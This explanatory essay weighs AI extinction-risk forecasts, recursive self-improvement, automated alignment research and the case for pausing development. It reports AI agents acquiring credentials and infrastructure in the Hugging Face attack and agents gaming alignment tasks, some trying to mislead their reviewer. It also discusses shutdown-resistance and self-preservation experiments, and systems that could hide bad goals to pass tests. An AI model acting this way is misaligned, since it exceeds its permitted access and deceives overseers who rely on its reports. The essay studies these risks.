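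Each side's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Relying on those people is sensible if they would change their minds only in response to good evidence. But the two groups could also wait for years, each watching people whose change of mind would not persuade the other group.

Experiments like those on blackmail and shutdown may do less to settle the dispute than their publicity suggests. FRI asked about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing convergent instrumental goals, such as self-preservation. Learning the answer would not have changed the median person's view in either group. One concerned participant thought such behavior was "not very difficult to demonstrate", so seeing it would reveal little. A skeptic took it to mean only that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own.

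Participants gave most of these forecasts in about ten minutes, and the sample was so small that few of the rankings were robust. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the two sides may have imagined different events when they answered the same question. If the question was about an AI resisting shutdown, a concerned participant might have pictured it defying a government, while a skeptic might have pictured something that only technically met the definition. A similar disagreement arose over Palisade's shutdown experiments.

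The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter under FRI's summary suggests this is because anyone predicting a break with history has no precedent and must rely on theory. Another replies that this is probably right, but still considers it a bad sign when such an argument fails to persuade people with an excellent forecasting record. Both points are fair, but that record is weak evidence of how well they can predict events as far off as 2100. In one large competition, the average question stayed open for only 214 days.

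### Whether the 2026 incidents changed anyone's mind

The attack on Hugging Face is relevant to the question about copying, resources and deactivation, but doesn't settle it. The agents met part of the question's requirements by acquiring credentials and infrastructure. However, Hugging Face shut them out, and they showed little interest in staying in operation. METR's investigators studied what the agents did and why, not whether leading models can do all three things outside a test. Even if METR concluded that they can, the 2023 forecasts imply that the median skeptic would move only to 1 percent.

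Another question in the table, about whether a developer would disable its own system after it sought power, fits the aftermath better. OpenAI has since shut down the research model behind most of the attack. This might qualify if the model cost at least $10 million to develop and if gathering other people's credentials to pass a test counts as seeking power. Based on the 2023 medians, a yes answer would raise the skeptics' estimate to 0.2 percent and the concerned group's to 30 percent. The incident would then have moved both groups in the same direction and left them further apart.

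Rosenberg and colleagues gave the participants aliases, so outsiders can't easily check whether any of them has since changed their mind. Some researchers have given their views publicly under their own names. Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

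The concerned group's most informative question was whether three of five researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. Christiano, Nanda and Soares are among the five, so at least one of them would have to do so. Their recent statements don't suggest that they are becoming much less worried, but Nanda's figure doesn't show how his view has changed, since it could be higher or lower than what he believed in 2023.

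Evan Hubinger's estimates have the same problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. In early 2024, he gave one route to catastrophe a 20 to 25 percent chance. They cover different events and periods, so comparing them doesn't show whether the summer's incidents made him more worried.

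Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, is among those who remain unpersuaded. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), published two months after the attack, he said the arguments for doomsday "don't really hold water" and called them science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. People who expect agents to break into computers when given hacking tools and an impossible task can see the attack as a security failure, while those who already expected AI systems to gather resources can see it as confirmation. We can't tell who learned anything from the attack without knowing what they expected beforehand, and few people outside FRI's study wrote that down.

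## Whether the answer can arrive in time, and how to decide without it

People could learn from the Hugging Face attack because they survived it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't survive the decisive failure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they separate the time before an AI system could defeat humanity from the time after. Developers can correct mistakes made before that point, but they can't find out whether their methods work on a system that powerful until they build one. If the methods fail then, nobody gets to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

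Paul Christiano agrees that people have to get the decisive try right, but in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky he rejected the claim that they can't learn much from earlier tries. He expects capability to grow in steps, with weaker systems showing many of the same problems while people can still study and fix them.

The probe comparison gives some support to both views. Engineers learn most of what they know from ground tests and from earlier probes that failed, which supports Christiano. But they also know how space differs from the laboratory. And unlike a probe, a system with bad goals might behave well in tests in order to be deployed, so even a long series of small failures could leave out the one that matters.

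### How much warning people would need

Who is right depends on how fast AI progresses, how visible its early failures are, and whether people act on them. Suppose the first clear sign of bad goals appears four doublings of capability before the point of no return, and that finding and fixing the cause takes 18 months. If capability doubles every year, people have four years, which is enough, but if it doubles every four months, they have 16 months, which is two months too few.

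MIRI expects AI to spend little time near human level. It cites Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go favors fast progress because the result is clear as soon as a game ends. Running a company or a laboratory gives slower and less certain feedback.

The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on the other two questions. OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first warning sign to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, but in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release. So developers sometimes act on a warning, but it may take a serious incident first.

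Governments are slower. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

### Whether AI research is running away

AI could progress much faster if AI systems did the research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

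The increase is steep, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Suppose Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest. A project would take 74 percent of the original time, so research would run about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's share were 90 percent, research would run ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. If the work divides up like this, most of the acceleration comes near the end, when there is least time to respond.

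Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when the process would sustain itself. They mean that AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. In their model, this happens if

(return to research) × (extra research per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1.

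Algorithmic progress reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. By the estimates they use, efficiency has tripled each year and research effort has roughly tripled too, so the first term is about 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and put the third term at about 6.5. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must increase research by more than about 15 percent.

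Cunningham and colleagues gauge how close companies are to the threshold using Anthropic engineers' estimate that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

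However, the 9 percent is an average, and they think the benefit per point is rising. If each of the first 12 points had added 5 percent, each of the last four would have had to add about 22 percent to reach the same fourfold gain. The latest models would then be above the threshold even though the average was below it. So the calculation is better evidence about the past two years than about the coming year.

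Other constraints could slow the process. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing on work other than final training runs. If more AI researchers shared the same machines, they would soon have to wait for them. Good data may run short, and the easiest improvements may run out. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the same economists, finds none of these reasons to expect a slowdown overwhelming and concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

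Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is likely to speed up first in areas where it can easily check its own work, such as software and mathematics. Whether a system has good goals is hard to check, so capability could grow quickly while knowledge of goals improved at about its present pace.

### Whether AI can find the answer too

The same AI systems could work on alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one problem at a time, such as deception, flattery or power-seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received a score. It then tried again, for up to two days. The agents had to preserve the small model's other abilities and weren't allowed to train it to imitate a stronger model.

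On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

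In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is a small example of one model helping to align a stronger one, as Garriga-Alonso and Leike hope will happen. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on the same audit.

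Such help is harder to trust without a score to judge it by. Even with scores, the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating was rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier result, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Opus 4.8 also did the final check for cheating, so the 2.4 percent leaves out any cheating the model didn't recognize in its own work.

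Chen and colleagues warn that alignment research may speed up less than capability research. A machine running for 30 days can complete 1,440 half-hour trials but only ten that last three days, and some failures may appear only in long tasks. They also point out that agents can't improve a score for a problem nobody has discovered.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AISI raise a more basic objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that AI systems could persuade people that a dangerous successor is safe even if none of those systems is trying to deceive anyone. Developers have to judge how a powerful system would behave from indirect evidence alone, and people are bad at weighing such evidence. If developers reward an AI for work that looks right to them, the mistakes that remain will be the ones they are least likely to catch.

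Even if each test is sound, combining their results can also lead to a badly wrong conclusion if the tests share an assumption. Suppose five tests would each miss a system with bad goals 20 percent of the time. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). But if there is a 10 percent chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all fail, all five will miss it at least one time in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same training.

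These two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. AI can already help with failures that people know how to measure, but working out the goals of a system that behaves well on every measure is a different problem. Faster alignment research also doesn't help much if progress toward superintelligence speeds up equally. If alignment needs six more years and superintelligence needs four, making both three times faster means alignment takes two years and superintelligence takes 16 months, so superintelligence still comes first. People would also have less time to make laws or change their minds.

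### What waiting is worth

If the answer may not arrive by itself, people have to decide whether to wait for it. Let p be the chance that a system has bad goals, L the loss if it does and someone launches it, and r the chance that waiting reveals those goals. If people would otherwise launch the system, and would cancel it on finding bad goals, waiting gains

r × p × L − the cost of delay.

Suppose p is 1 percent, L is 20 times the benefit of success, and r is 50 percent. Launching immediately has a positive expected value, because the expected benefit of 0.99 exceeds the expected loss of 0.20. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.10, so it is better than launching immediately if the delay sacrifices less than 10 percent of the benefit. If people could repair the system instead of canceling it, that limit would rise to 10.5 percent.

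The table keeps p and L the same and assumes that each year of delay costs 2.5 percent of the benefit.

| What waiting achieves | Gain, as a share of the benefit | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals bad goals half the time | 10% | 4 years |
| Reveals bad goals half the time, but a rival has an 80% chance of launching an equally flawed system anyway | 2% | About 10 months |
| Reveals bad goals 1 time in 20 | 1% | About 5 months |
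| Never reveals bad goals | 0% | None |

The last row gives the pessimists' case against simply waiting. If a system can hide its goals from every available test, another year of the same tests is useless, and the time has to be used to develop better tests or safer ways of building the system. The second row shows why one company gains little by stopping alone. It bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while most of the danger remains.

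The calculation also changes for anyone who thinks bad goals are more likely. With L at 20, launching without further evidence is worthwhile only if p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. The median AI researcher in the December 2024 survey gave a 10 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Someone who put p at 10 percent would wait for reassuring evidence before launching. If tests catch bad goals 80 percent of the time, a clean result lowers p to 2.2 percent, which is low enough to launch. If tests catch them only half the time, a clean result lowers p to 5.3 percent, which is still too high.

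Waiting can even do harm if people are wrong about r. Suppose they believe their tests catch 80 percent of bad systems when the tests catch none. A clean result would persuade them to launch a system with a 10 percent chance of bad goals, which they would not otherwise have launched.

### The case against delay

Delay costs lives if superintelligence could save them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy as long as

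(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

These numbers depend mostly on what Bostrom counts as a loss. In his model, a person killed by AI loses 40 years, while success would add 1,360, so L is about 3 percent of the benefit instead of 20 times the benefit. The larger figure fits the view that humanity has a long and good future even without superintelligence, and that extinction would destroy it. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the paper. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reply that appears to be his says he wouldn't endorse this way of evaluating the question, all things considered.

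Even when he counts only existing people, Bostrom doesn't always favor launching immediately. If the initial risk is p₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate s, the best delay in years is

t = (1/s) · ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400). When the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. It produces these results:

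| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense here only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A long wait is unnecessary if research quickly makes the risk low enough to launch, and many people would die waiting if research were very slow. Bostrom notes that waiting would be much less harmful if a medical breakthrough came without superintelligence. For example, people who expected the rate of aging to fall by 90 percent within five years might prefer to launch in 50 years.

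He expects a pause to be most useful once developers have a system capable enough to launch but before they use it widely, because they could then study the real system. He therefore favors reaching that stage quickly and then slowing down. He guesses that progress would be fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause.

Bostrom's advice depends on an advanced AI system being safe to study before it is launched. In the version of his model that includes tests, a system with an 80 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80 percent of the time. That seems right for an unreliable system, but a treacherous one would pass the tests, and a person following Bostrom's policy would launch it early. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it may already be too late by the time there is such a system to study.

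Bostrom's practical warnings about pauses don't depend on his numbers. A pause could come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause later. It could push work into secret or military programs. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive when it ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might take an oppressive government, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, but notes that leads are currently only a few months.

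How much risk is acceptable also depends on who decides. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish actors should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might persuade them to launch sooner instead of making everyone safer. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström responds to Bostrom, whose work he considers an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

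Bostrom is right that waiting does harm, and anyone who favors a long delay should be willing to say how many deaths they would accept for it. But his strongest numbers depend on leaving out everyone not yet born, a large omission when the risk is human extinction.

### Attempts to buy time

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued for this because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

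Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He doesn't ask companies to stop training models. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models. He therefore sides with Christiano in the dispute about early failures. The extra time is much less useful if researchers can't learn from current models how a superintelligence would behave.

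Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster.

Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit misuse, but it would not stop a dangerous system from causing harm before release. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, for example, which came from agents in an internal test.

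Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. It had some reason to, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Such restrictions may protect the American lead that makes a slowdown feasible, but they also make the third step harder.

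Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. This is a fair criticism of the calculation above, which treats p as a constant. A year that developers spend reducing p can be worthwhile even if they learn nothing about the system's goals.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the five principles Amodei proposes for new laws: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection matters because careful work helps only if somebody knows what to do. Aircraft makers can follow a checklist because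 earlier engineers learned what makes aircraft crash, but nobody has one for giving a superintelligence good goals.

A speed limit on AI development would also require a way to measure the speed. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public data on the share of companies' research computing that goes to running AI systems as researchers, and found none. They have published a list of measurements that companies could safely release, including the share of technical advances that AI produces. Embedded evaluators could collect these numbers long before anyone agreed on a limit.
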